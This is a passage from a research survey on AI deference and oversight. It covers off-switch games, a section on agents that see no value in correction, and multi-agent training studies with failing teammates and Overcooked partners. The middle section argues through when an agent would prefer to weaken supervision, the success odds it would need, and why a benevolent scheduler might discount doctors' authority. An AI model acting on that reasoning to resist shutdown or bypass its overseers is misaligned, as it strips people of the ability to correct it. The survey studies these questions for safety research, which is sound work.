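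In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, the learning robot's advantage grew over time and its obedience fell, until it followed an order only if the order was the best choice. When humans were less rational, the robot had more to gain in the long run but learned more slowly, because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

A robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about can do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a delivery robot that doesn't account for noise would treat an order to avoid a bedroom window as a mistake and ignore it. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still eventually learned the human's preferences.

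Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model is missing something. With one standard method of estimation, a robot should agree with almost any sensible order when that order is its only evidence. If it often disagrees, its model is probably incomplete, and it should simply obey. In their tests, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

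### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters about the robot's plan. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* and find that a robot may have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their example, a human wants a robot to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The robot has either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

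| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks before running the code, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is 1. It rises to 7/4 if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human then knows from a question that the code is modern, and again refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. Neither the robot nor the human is overconfident or careless. The robot sometimes acts alone because the human learns more from a question if the robot does not always ask.

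The robot can always defer without loss if it knows nothing that the human doesn't, and it never needs to defer if the human knows nothing that it doesn't. Garber and colleagues show that, between these extremes, the robot can defer less as the human learns more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot always asks. When the human can see the whole number, the best plan is for the robot to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3.

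A robot can also become less deferential when it can send the human only limited messages. But if it can report everything it has observed, there is always at least one best plan in which it leaves the decision to the human. Reporting is like helping an unreliable partner, because it improves the human's decisions without taking any of them away.

Garber and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for each question and another for each time the human looks into a proposal. In one of its cases, asking about every proposal instead of only the bad ones increases the total penalty. It can also lead the human to shut down good proposals, because a question no longer signals that anything is wrong.

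Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff may capture only part of what people want, so people might reasonably prefer an agent that asks more often than the best plan requires. Designers therefore should not necessarily build the agent that scores highest in these games.

### An agent that sees no value in correction

Suppose an agent considers its goal settled and is certain that it will pursue the goal without error. If a supervisor stops it, the agent learns nothing and avoids no mistake that it thinks it could have made, so to this agent the supervisor is only a hazard, like lightning.

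If an agent's project is worth 100 if completed, and there is a 10% chance that the supervisor will end it before it produces anything, the project is worth 90 on average. The agent would therefore prefer an otherwise identical world in which nobody could intervene. The same is true of almost any goal that takes time to reach, so this is a case of instrumental convergence.

The agent may still have no good way to act on this preference. If it tried to weaken the supervision and the supervisor found out, it would probably lose the whole project. The attempt would need a better than 90% chance of success to be worth more than accepting supervision, or better than 99% if the supervisor had only a 1% chance of intervening. So an agent that gives people little reason to stop it also has little to gain from resisting them. It might also need those people for electricity and repairs.

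A dependence penalty makes the attempt more attractive, just as it favoured seizing the mining town. Here D is 100, so a weight of 0.4 lowers the required chance of success from 90% to 50%, provided the penalty ends once the agent escapes supervision.

An agent with a benevolent goal may still have reason to reduce human oversight. If it wants people to flourish, it has a strong reason not to harm them, but people can be healthy and content while somebody else makes all their decisions. Suppose a system schedules treatment for 100,000 patients, and five doctors can halt it. If the system is certain that its schedule is best, it will treat every halt as a harm to patients. If its goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, it will count the doctors' loss of authority as a harm to five people at most.

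That conclusion depends on what the goal includes. If patients are worse off when no accountable doctor can intervene, all 100,000 lose something. If the goal treats the doctors' authority as a rule, no gain in welfare can justify breaking it.

The assumption that the agent sees no value in correction is also strong. An agent can be certain of its goal and still expect to make mistakes. A surgical robot might have no doubt that the patient should survive but know that it sometimes misreads scans. If a surgeon would catch most of these errors, the robot has reason to leave the surgeon in charge of the off switch and accept an occasional needless interruption. This reason weakens as the robot gets better at reading scans, unless the surgeon improves too.

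In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley considers an agent that cares about what happens after an attempt to interfere with its shutdown button, but not about the attempt itself. Under some further assumptions about rational choice, such an agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome of staying on.

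Thorstad replies that this ignores how a request can change an agent's preferences. If people urgently ask an agent to shut down, the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and the agent may then prefer to stop. The agent may also care about respecting requests. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something revolting than leave it alone, but prefers to drop it when told to.

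The appeal to evidence works only if the agent thinks people may know something it doesn't, which is an assumption of the off-switch game. A preference for respecting requests would presumably have to come from training. Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts resistance needs to argue that training will fail to produce these attitudes, but the example of the dog does not show that training will succeed.

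### Telling a correction from a failure

A designer who penalizes dependence has to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose a hospital robot relies on a pharmacist, who hands it medicines and can also order it to stop. The pharmacist fails as a partner if they forget to hand over a package, but corrects the robot if they stop it from taking the package to the wrong ward. The robot does not complete the delivery in either case, so a penalty based on completed deliveries does not distinguish the failure from the correction.

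The designer could base the penalty on what is good for the patients instead. But the robot would have to estimate that, and it most needs correction when its estimate is wrong. If it is wrongly convinced that the package belongs on ward 3, it will treat an order to go to ward 5 as the pharmacist's mistake.

A better approach is to ask who gave the order. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent that defers to people with legitimate authority from one that follows any instruction, even a malicious one. By this standard, the pharmacist's order to stop is legitimate even if the pharmacist has misread the label, while a passing visitor's order is not, even if the visitor is right. The robot can check a person's role without judging the delivery. Somebody still has to decide who has authority when the developer, the hospital and the patient disagree, which the paper treats as partly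 a governance question. According to the paper, how to design an agent that accepts legitimate correction but refuses misuse is still an unsolved problem.

After deciding who has authority, the designer can exclude those people's orders from the penalty. For the gardening robot, this removes the 10L penalty for deferring. But nothing then encourages deference, and at 95% confidence the robot still bypasses an owner who errs more than 5% of the time. Leaving the pharmacist out of D altogether would exempt too much, because the robot could then rely on the pharmacist for ordinary work without penalty.

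Making a confident agent defer requires adding something to its objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds separate terms for deference and for people's access to the off switch, and ranks them strictly above the task, so no improvement in the task or reduction in D can make up for a loss of oversight. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also separates shutdown from the task. It attaches a shutdown instruction to every act, and the human communicates that instruction along with their task preferences.

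Deference can also come from training. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses between acting and asking, and it learns to ask because of the rewards it receives, even if it is certain of its goal. Whether it defers in a new situation depends on what it has learned. Training with unreliable partners might reduce deference if it taught the agent to respond less to signals from others, including an order to stop.

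Another proposal is to make the agent indifferent to how long it runs, which avoids the need to tell corrections from failures. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in grid worlds to collect coins efficiently without favouring longer or shorter runs. Thorstad objects that this indifference can make an agent forgo large gains. When an ordinary agent would delay shutdown to collect more coins, an indifferent one does so only half the time, however many it could gain.

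Such an agent has no reason to resist a shutdown, whether the shutdown is a correction or a mistake. But a dependence penalty that counted shutdowns as failures would give it a reason, because it would score higher if nobody could shut it down.

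## Training experiments with failing teammates

Agents in a team usually train with teammates that all do their part, so each agent learns to rely on what the others normally do. The whole team can then fail when one member breaks down or someone else takes it over. Researchers have tried several ways to prepare agents for this, and their experiments show how agents behave after learning that they cannot always rely on one another. However, none of the methods below penalizes D itself.

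### Preparing for the worst case

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, train each agent as if all the others were working against it. Their method, M3DDPG, extends MADDPG, a standard algorithm in which each agent learns to estimate its future reward from the situation and everyone's actions. M3DDPG uses that estimate to find the small change in the other agents' actions that would hurt the agent most, and trains the agent to do well despite it. A parameter, α, sets the size of the change, and when α is zero the method is the same as MADDPG. A larger α prepares agents for worse behaviour from the others but makes learning harder, and if α is too large they may never learn a good policy.

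The tests used four small games with teammates and opponents, such as one in which three slow predators chase faster prey. M3DDPG agents did better than MADDPG agents when the two played each other and when each faced an opponent trained purely to disrupt it. The method was mainly a defence against opponents who change their strategy, but Li, Wu and colleagues found that training with smaller changes to teammates' actions helped too. They acknowledge that an agent trained this way has only met small departures from normal behaviour and may do badly against drastic ones. In *ROMAX*, Sun, Kim and How (2021) also train agents against the worst change in other agents' policies, but approximate that change differently.

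Worst-case training can make agents too pessimistic. Suppose a robot can carry a heavy item worth 10 with a partner, or a light item worth 3 alone. If the partner drops its end 5% of the time, the heavy item is worth 9.5 on average. But if the robot trains with a partner that always drops its end, it gets nothing for the heavy item and learns to carry the light one. This withdrawal happens without any penalty on dependence.

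Training against small disturbances avoids this but may not prepare the robot for a partner that actually drops its end. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that a team's robustness to small disturbances affecting every agent is a poor predictor of its robustness to a large disturbance affecting one. They think this explains why M3DDPG agents fail when a single teammate malfunctions badly.

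A designer could instead train the team on every possible combination of sound and hostile members. With ten robots, there are 1,023 combinations with at least one hostile member, so the team would get little practice with each.

### Penalizing information

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) does without hostile teammates in training. Its method, MIR3, trains agents in a team where everyone does their part, but changes the reward at each step from r to

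r − L × I(h; a)

Here h is the history of what the agents have observed and done, a is their next actions, and L is the weight of the penalty. I(h; a) is the mutual information between h and a, which measures how much knowing the history helps predict the actions. It is zero if the agents would act with the same probabilities whatever the history.

When a teammate breaks down, its mistakes change what the other agents see and therefore what they do. Agents that react less to what they see are less easily misled. The penalty also keeps them close to actions that usually work, such as approaching the enemy and attacking in the video game StarCraft II.

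The paper supports this reasoning by deriving a lower bound on the sum of the team's performance when every member is sound and its worst-case performance averaged over the combinations of hostile members. Both terms include a bonus for varied behaviour. The bound is the expected total of the penalized reward above, so training on that reward raises the bound.

The derivation assumes that all histories are equally likely when averaged over the possible attacks. The paper concedes that this may be false and that the floor may be far below the team's actual performance. The derivation also drops the rewards the team earns under attack, which is valid only if those rewards cannot be negative. The theory therefore gives a reason to try the penalty, but a designer cannot use it to work out how much the team would lose if a particular robot failed.

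### MIR3 in StarCraft and on real robots

The StarCraft tests used six battles in which a separate agent controlled each unit. After training a team, the researchers froze its policy, handed one unit to an adversary and trained that adversary to make the team lose. They gave the team an extra unit to keep the battles winnable. In one battle, four marines, one of them controlled by the adversary, faced three enemy marines.

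MIR3 teams withstood these attacks better than teams trained with M3DDPG, ROMAX or two other robust methods, even though they had never met a hostile teammate. MADDPG agents followed the traitor forward without shooting and died. Agents trained with the other robust methods were harder to mislead but no longer concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time. MIR3 agents resisted the traitor and still focused their fire, though they sometimes failed to coordinate in a larger battle of nine marines against eight.

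With a suitable weight, the penalty slightly improved cooperation when every teammate was working properly. In the battle used to tune the weight, values up to 0.0005 made the team more robust. Above that, the agents could no longer use what they saw, and their performance collapsed with or without a traitor. The method added between 3% and 17% to the training time of the underlying algorithms, whereas ROMAX took more than four times as long as MADDPG on the robot task described next.

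In that task, ten robots had to gather in one place. The researchers trained the policies in simulation, then ran them on real e-puck2 robots, which are small and wheeled, in an arena two metres square. With hostile robots in the group, MIR3 earned 14.29% more reward on average than the best competing method. The result is encouraging because real robots collide and misread their sensors, but it comes from one task in one small arena.

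The simulated robots also show how agents can rely too much on teammates. MADDPG robots had learned to form a tight group and wait for the rest to join them. When a hostile robot stayed away, they kept waiting. MIR3 robots chased it, although nobody had trained them to chase. The reward for gathering is enough to explain this, without assuming that the robots were trying to control an uncooperative partner. The behaviour did not appear on the real robots.

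### A signal that is usually right

The following example does not come from the paper. An agent receives a signal, left or right, and both are equally common. The signal is correct 80% of the time. The agent earns 1 for the correct action and 0 for the other.

If the agent follows the signal with probability q, it earns 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q on average. Its actions carry ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) of information about the signal, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Subtracting L times the information from the reward and setting the derivative to zero gives the best policy:

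q = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 / L))

| L | Chance of following the signal | Average reward, signal 80% correct | Average reward, signal always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

A heavier penalty reduces both what the agent earns from a good signal and what it loses if someone takes over the sender. At L = 3, the agent is almost immune to sabotage, but it earns little more than it would by tossing a coin.

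The two signals could also be a supervisor's orders to stop or carry on. The formula would be the same, because mutual information doesn't depend on who sent a signal or why. At L = 1, the agent would disobey 35% of orders to stop, even though obeying would earn it more reward.

The problem is worse for rare orders. If only one order in ten is an order to stop, and either order is still right 80% of the time, the best policy for any L above about 0.27 is to always carry on, even when told to stop. The agent gives up only 0.06 of average reward by doing this, so a designer who looked only at average performance might not notice.

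These weights are not comparable with those in the StarCraft tests, where rewards are on a different scale. The StarCraft tests also did not include orders to stop. In principle, a simple fix for the problem is to penalize only the information that the history adds once the order is known. The agent then incurs no penalty for obeying and follows the order every time.

### Reacting to a partner and needing one

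A penalty on information is different from a penalty on dependence. Suppose two robots lift a load together at noon every day, following a fixed timetable. Their actions at noon don't depend on anything they have seen, so the information penalty is zero. But if the load is worth 10 and neither can lift it alone, each robot's D is 10.

One of the robots could reduce its D by first checking whether its partner is there. If it is, the robot helps lift the load and earns 10, and if not, it carries something worth 3 by itself. This lowers its D to 7. But its action now depends on what it saw, so MIR3 would penalize it. A heavy enough penalty would make it stop looking, and its D could go back up to 10. MIR3 often makes agents less vulnerable to their teammates, but it can also stop them from noticing that a teammate has failed.

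An earlier method, introduced in *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), instead rewards agents when their actions carry information about one another's. Kim, Jung and colleagues reason that agents coordinate better when each can predict what the others will do. To link the agents' choices, they feed the same random number into every agent's policy. The resulting teams outperformed MADDPG and other algorithms on tasks that required coordination.

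A team could score well on both methods, although one seems to tighten cooperation and the other to loosen it. Suppose two robots use the same random number to choose between two loads, and that number is not part of their histories. Each robot's action then predicts the other's perfectly but gives no information about what either has seen. If one robot breaks down, the other still goes to the right load but cannot lift it alone.

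### Newer methods

Researchers have recently returned to training with faults, but they choose the faults more carefully. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) add a program called the Switcher, which decides which teammate should malfunction during training and when. The Switcher is penalized for every malfunction, so it learns to reserve them for when they do the most harm. In a traffic game, it concentrated them at junctions and at the points where vehicles enter or leave. Without this penalty, the Switcher can cause malfunctions all the time, and the agents become overcautious, as in older worst-case training.

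This method, MARTA, raised the final score by 44.6% in the item-collecting game described earlier, where robots combine their levels to pick things up. In StarCraft battles, the gain over the underlying algorithm alone was 114.9% with three marines but only 9.3% with eight. A small team has fewer members to cover for a faulty one, so it gains more from learning how to respond. MARTA did about as well as a rival method called EIR when the same agent was always faulty, and better when the fault moved from agent to agent.

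In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) attack one agent and then the teammates that come to its aid. An agent that always turns to the same few helpers does badly under this attack, so their training method, WALL, encourages cooperation across the whole team. The agents learn to rely on more of their teammates, which is similar to finding a second partner.

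In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) randomly split the team into two groups at the start of each training episode. They hide each group from the other and sometimes replace the smaller group's actions with ones largely unrelated to what the larger group is doing, such as retreating. They then test the trained team, which they call IBAL, with some members missing.

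The table shows the percentage of battles won by IBAL and by QMIX, the standard algorithm that IBAL builds on. Both sides start with the same units, before any go missing.

| Units on each side | QMIX, full team | QMIX, one missing | IBAL, full team | IBAL, one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 96.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 25.0 |
| 5 mixed units | 97.6 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 81.7 |
| 8 marines | 92.8 | 13.3 | 99.3 | 87.0 |
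| 10 mixed units, one a medic | 98.6 | 51.0 | 99.7 | 92.7 |

The drop when a unit goes missing comes close to measuring D directly, except that only one partner fails. With eight marines, the drop is 79.5 percentage points for QMIX and 12.3 for IBAL. The best earlier method in the comparison won only 25.4% of battles with a marine missing. Seven marines could evidently beat eight most of the time, so most of the QMIX team's dependence on its eighth member came from how it had learned to fight. The smallest team may have depended more on numbers, since even after IBAL training, two marines beat three only a quarter of the time. With two units missing, no method could win the battles in the first three rows.

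IBAL agents learned to keep relying on teammates they needed. When one marine was in danger, a healthier one moved up to hold the front line. When an attack drove the medic away, wounded units followed it, got treatment and returned to the fight.

Success against one kind of failure often doesn't carry over to another. With eight marines, WALL won 85.5% of battles against the attack it had trained on but only 13.5% against the interaction-breaking attack. In 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, Li, Mao and colleagues likewise found that teams that coped with faulty actions did not reliably cope with faulty observations or a changed environment. Training for good cooperation also made teams more robust to mild disturbances, but helped much less against severe ones.

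Ordinary training settings also matter a great deal. Li, Mao and colleagues raised robustness by 34.78% on average by choosing the best settings for each task, without using any special method, so some of the reported differences between robust methods might come from tuning. The newer papers don't settle which method is best. Lee, Kang and colleagues left MIR3 and MARTA out of their comparison, and Mguni and colleagues compared MARTA with M3DDPG and EIR. It is fairly clear that training can make simulated teams much less dependent on any one member without weakening normal cooperation, but much less clear that a team trained for one kind of failure is ready for another.

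### No direct test of a dependence penalty

The agents in these experiments have few ways to become less dependent. A StarCraft unit can move, attack, stop and sometimes heal, but it cannot build another unit, make itself stronger or take over a teammate's controls. A robot in the item-collecting game cannot raise its own level. These agents can help one another, spread their reliance over more teammates or withdraw. The tests can therefore reveal looser cooperation, but the absence of any attempt at control is almost no evidence of what agents with more options would do.

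In most of these tasks the whole team also shares one reward, which leaves little room for conflict.

None of these studies trains agents with an explicit penalty on dependence and then measures whether they gather more resources than the task requires. Researchers could adapt the item-collecting game to test this by letting each robot spend time repairing a teammate, raising its own level or taking over a teammate's controls. One group would train with reliable partners, another with unreliable partners, and a third with the same unreliable partners plus a penalty on D. Researchers could estimate D by rerunning episodes with the partners switched off. If robots in the first group took over teammates, that would suggest that control is generally useful. Any increase in takeovers from the first group to the second would be due to unreliable partners, and only a further increase in the third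 could be attributed to the penalty.

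## Experiments in which agents do a shared task alone

An agent can end up working alone even if its objective doesn't penalize dependence and its partner never breaks down. Researchers have found this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, a standard test of whether trained agents can cooperate with people.

### The cooking game

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the research version of the game. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, which earns each of them a reward of 20. At each step a cook can move, wait or interact with whatever is in front of it, for example by putting an onion on a counter.

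The layout of the kitchen determines whether a cook needs help. In Forced Coordination, a counter that neither cook can cross separates the one with the onions and dishes from the one with the pots and serving hatch. If either cook stops working, there is no soup, so each cook's D is the whole reward.

In Counter Circuit, each cook can reach everything by walking around a long counter in the middle. One cook can make soup alone, but the pair can work much more efficiently by passing onions over the counter, according to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent tests. Passing is riskier, because a cook who leaves onions on the counter and waits for soup gets nothing if the partner ignores the onions.

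### Training for unfamiliar partners

In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself. The two copies settle on habits that suit each other but may not suit anyone else. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), people played with trained agents in a small kitchen where either cook could do every step. If a person put plates on several counters, the agents got stuck. They stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they could do everything the next soup required.

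Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner one has never met. To train an agent for it, researchers usually train a pool of partners first, then train the agent with partners drawn from that pool. Fictitious co-play (FCP) fills the pool with self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) adds a bonus for variety within the pool. Another method, COLE, concentrates on partners with which the agent cooperates badly.

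Hidden-utility self-play (HSP) gives some of the partners their own preferences. Yu, Gao and colleagues developed it in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) after seeing an FCP agent spoil a person's plans. In a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, every partner in the FCP pool had learned to make onion soup, which took fewer moves. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and made it worthless.

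### Counting who helps whom

Researchers usually judge these methods by the team's reward, but in Counter Circuit a team can earn a good reward while one cook does all the work. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often one cook made use of something the other had done.

They describe each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before a cook can take it, and its effects, the facts it makes true or false. For example, an onion being on the counter is an effect of putting it there and a precondition for picking it up. If one cook puts the onion down and the other picks it up, the first action has made the second possible, and the pair of actions is an interdependence.

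Handing an onion from one cook to another is a constructive interdependence if the onion also contributes to the goal by ending up in a soup and doesn't travel in a loop. This means the first cook can't get it back in the same state, and the second can't have held it in that state before. Two cooks who hand an onion back and forth therefore score nothing for it.

Biswas and colleagues also counted every action that the partner could have built on, such as putting an onion on the counter, as an attempt to cooperate. If the partner did nothing with the onion, the attempt went unanswered. The cook's intention did not matter, so putting an onion down just to free their hands also counted as an attempt.

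### A scripted partner

The first test took place in Counter Circuit. A scripted partner kept leaving onions on the counter, and the trained agent was supposed to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. Over 50 runs, teams with COLE scored 36 on average, with 0.60 constructive interdependencies per run, compared with about 4.4 if both cooks had followed the passing strategy. Teams with MEP scored 43.3, with 0.83 constructive interdependencies out of a possible 6.6. The paper's text gives 1.83, but either number is far below 6.6. COLE left 89% of the partner's attempts unanswered and MEP 76%, so both must have fetched most of their onions themselves.

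HSP and FCP did not respond to any attempt and earned nothing. One cook can do everything in this kitchen, so these agents were not self-sufficient either. *Melting Pot 2.0* tests self-sufficiency more directly with a scenario in which the partner never moves, and the agent has to detect this and do the whole job.

In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained their own FCP agents and found a likely reason for this kind of failure. The partners in the pool mostly fetched onions, so the final agent rarely had to. With new partners, it put no onions in pots and only scooped up and served soup. Such an agent never responds to a passed onion, so its interdependence is zero, even though it depends completely on someone else to fill the pot.

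### Simulated and human partners

When the agents played with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's team had 10.23 constructive interdependencies and HSP's had 1.82. Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with simulated humans, models that imitate recorded human play. With these partners, MEP scored 140 in Counter Circuit, where its interdependence was 1.05, and 180 in Forced Coordination, where it was 29.5. The self-play results list the same two interdependence values for MEP, which may be a copying error.

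Of the 36 students recruited for the tests with people, five took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. Each participant played 16 rounds with different trained agents. The table gives the averages. Cooperation was optional in the Counter Circuit kitchen and required in Forced Coordination.

| Agent | Reward, optional | Constructive interdependencies, optional | People's attempts unanswered, optional | Reward, required | Constructive interdependencies, required | People's attempts unanswered, required |
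|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

Reward correlated strongly with constructive interdependence when cooperation was required (r = 0.81) but only weakly when it was optional (r = 0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reliable sign of cooperation only when cooperation is required.

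The strong correlation is largely a result of the kitchen's layout, though. Every soup in Forced Coordination needs three onions and a dish from the other side of the counter, which makes four handovers. At a reward of 20 per soup, the averages in the table come to almost exactly four constructive interdependencies per soup for all four agents. In Counter Circuit, they come to between 0.4 and 0.9. These low numbers are more informative because the cooks in Counter Circuit could choose whether to hand items over.

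Some unanswered attempts are probably harmless. Even in Forced Coordination, the agents left more than a third of people's attempts unanswered, perhaps because people put down onions faster than the agents could use them. This presumably happened in Counter Circuit too, but it is unlikely to explain why 70% to 98% of attempts there went unanswered.

The participants had a better opinion of the agents than you would expect from these numbers. In Counter Circuit, they gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, significantly above the neutral score of 3. Biswas and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone. But participants may also have noticed help that the measure leaves out, since two cooks who each fill their own pot and keep out of each other's way are dividing the work even if they never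 pass anything.

Constructive interdependence also differs from D. An agent that takes twenty onions from the counter, and would fetch its own if they stopped coming, has high constructive interdependence but perhaps only a small D.

### A reward for interdependence

Biswas and colleagues then tried changing the training reward to

task reward + 0.3 × reward for constructive interdependencies

They trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million time steps with and without the extra term. Constructive interdependence rose throughout training with the term and hardly changed without it. The task reward was similar in both cases.

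This is almost the reverse of a dependence penalty, and it suggests that designers can get more cooperation without losing performance. But the experiment is preliminary. It compares training curves and does not test the retrained agents with people. The extra term also rewards a handover whether or not it saves time, so a large enough weight could make an agent pass onions it should have put straight in the pot. A penalty such as MIR3's, which discourages agents from reacting to what they see, might make them ignore even more of their partners' onions.

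### Poor exploration or unreliable partners

None of these agents had a reason to avoid dependence as such, although giving up the gains of joint work looks like withdrawal. Biswas and colleagues attribute the behavior to a lack of exploration. When a task can be done in several ways, agents rarely try the cooperative ones during training and settle on one that doesn't need a partner. Alternatively, the agents may have tried passing onions and learned that their partners often ignored them.

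These explanations overlap more than they seem to. In an example from *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two agents each choose A, B or C. They earn 3 if both choose A, but lose 6 if only one does. If all other combinations are worth 0, an agent should choose A only if its partner does so more than 2/5 of the time. At the start of training, both agents choose at random, so each picks A only 1/3 of the time. Each therefore learns to avoid A, although choosing it together would be best. While it is still exploring, a working partner is as unreliable as a faulty one. The general problem is known as relative overgeneralization, which *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) describes as a preference for actions that do well with arbitrary partners over actions that do best with the right one.

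The two-stage methods make the explanations even harder to separate. An FCP pool deliberately includes half-trained partners, so even after the first stage, the final agent trains with many cooks who don't do their part.

Some evidence counts against the idea that the agents were being cautious. A cook that had learned not to trust its partner should still make soup by itself, but HSP and FCP served none with the scripted partner. The agents that stood in corners weren't protecting themselves from anything. All these agents seem to have been in situations that their training had not covered.

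Teiletche and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by training agents with eight partners that had between one and eight distinct behaviours among them. With one or two behaviours, every agent failed completely with at least one new partner. With three or more, the worst result was much better. The behaviours may also have differed in how helpful they were, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of reliability.

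The experiment with the extra reward is weak evidence against the exploration account. If passing onions is much faster and the agents only needed to discover it, the task reward should have risen once they did. But five million training steps may have been too few. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained each of their agents for 3 billion steps in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

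### Partners of varying skill

A few studies have varied how good or dependable the partner is. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a soup-making game with partners that were fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, or the other way round. An extra action let the agent choose which of the two jobs its partner did, and it learned to give partners the job they were faster at. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game for one with the opposite strengths, soup production recovered as the agent changed the assignment.

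Mon-Williams and colleagues could read a partner's speed from the agent's internal state, but much less accurately if the agent had no power to assign jobs. In another experiment, the agent couldn't see its partner, which acted at random anywhere from 5% to 95% of the time. Agents trained with this range of partners averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner.

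An agent that meets poor partners in training can learn to make better use of them. In the first experiment it did so through a form of control, but the designers had given it that control, so the result doesn't show whether unreliable partners would make an agent spend resources to gain control.

Qu and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of distrust, because they varied how strongly agents guarded against departures from their partners' expected behaviour. In their version of the kitchen, the team earned points for picking up an onion and putting it in a pot, but each agent lost a little whenever it moved. In all 30 runs with ordinary training, one agent avoided moving and left the work to the other. When the agents guarded more strongly, both contributed and they earned more.

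A simpler game in the same paper shows that contributing is not always the same as cooperating. Both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. If only one works, the other receives 1 for free, but has a D of 1 because it would get nothing if the worker stopped. As the players become more wary, each becomes more likely to work in case the other doesn't. If both always work, each has a D of 0, but their combined payoff is 1.2 instead of 1.6 because one of them works unnecessarily. Distrust can thus make both agents self-sufficient but less efficient as a pair when one agent could do the task alone.

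Some risk aversion may still help an agent work with unfamiliar partners. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also finds that risk-averse agents do better in Overcooked with partners they haven't trained with, and attributes this mainly to the risk aversion.

Zhang and colleagues' agents adjust how much they rely on a partner during the game. The researchers trained six partners in randomly generated kitchens, kept early, middle and late versions of each, and trained the final agents with all of them. In one situation, an agent holding an onion is near two pots. The nearer pot contains one onion and the other contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot and leave the partner to bring the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to go to the other pot and complete a soup itself. This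 is a sensible response to a difference in skill, and the agent can rely on its next partner more if that partner is better.

In tests with 73 people, these agents earned more reward than FCP, MEP and three other methods in Counter Circuit and a second kitchen. Participants also rated them the most adaptable. Zhang and colleagues measured reward and people's opinions but did not count how often the agents used what their partners had left for them.

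Language models have since made rapid progress on the same problem. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to play a harder version of Overcooked. In one kitchen where partners have to agree on a convention during the game, programs from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points together, while the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 23. Some of the programs took on complementary roles and noticed when a partner departed from a convention. This is strong evidence that programs can cooperate with unfamiliar programs, but it is again based on scores rather than a count of interdependencies.

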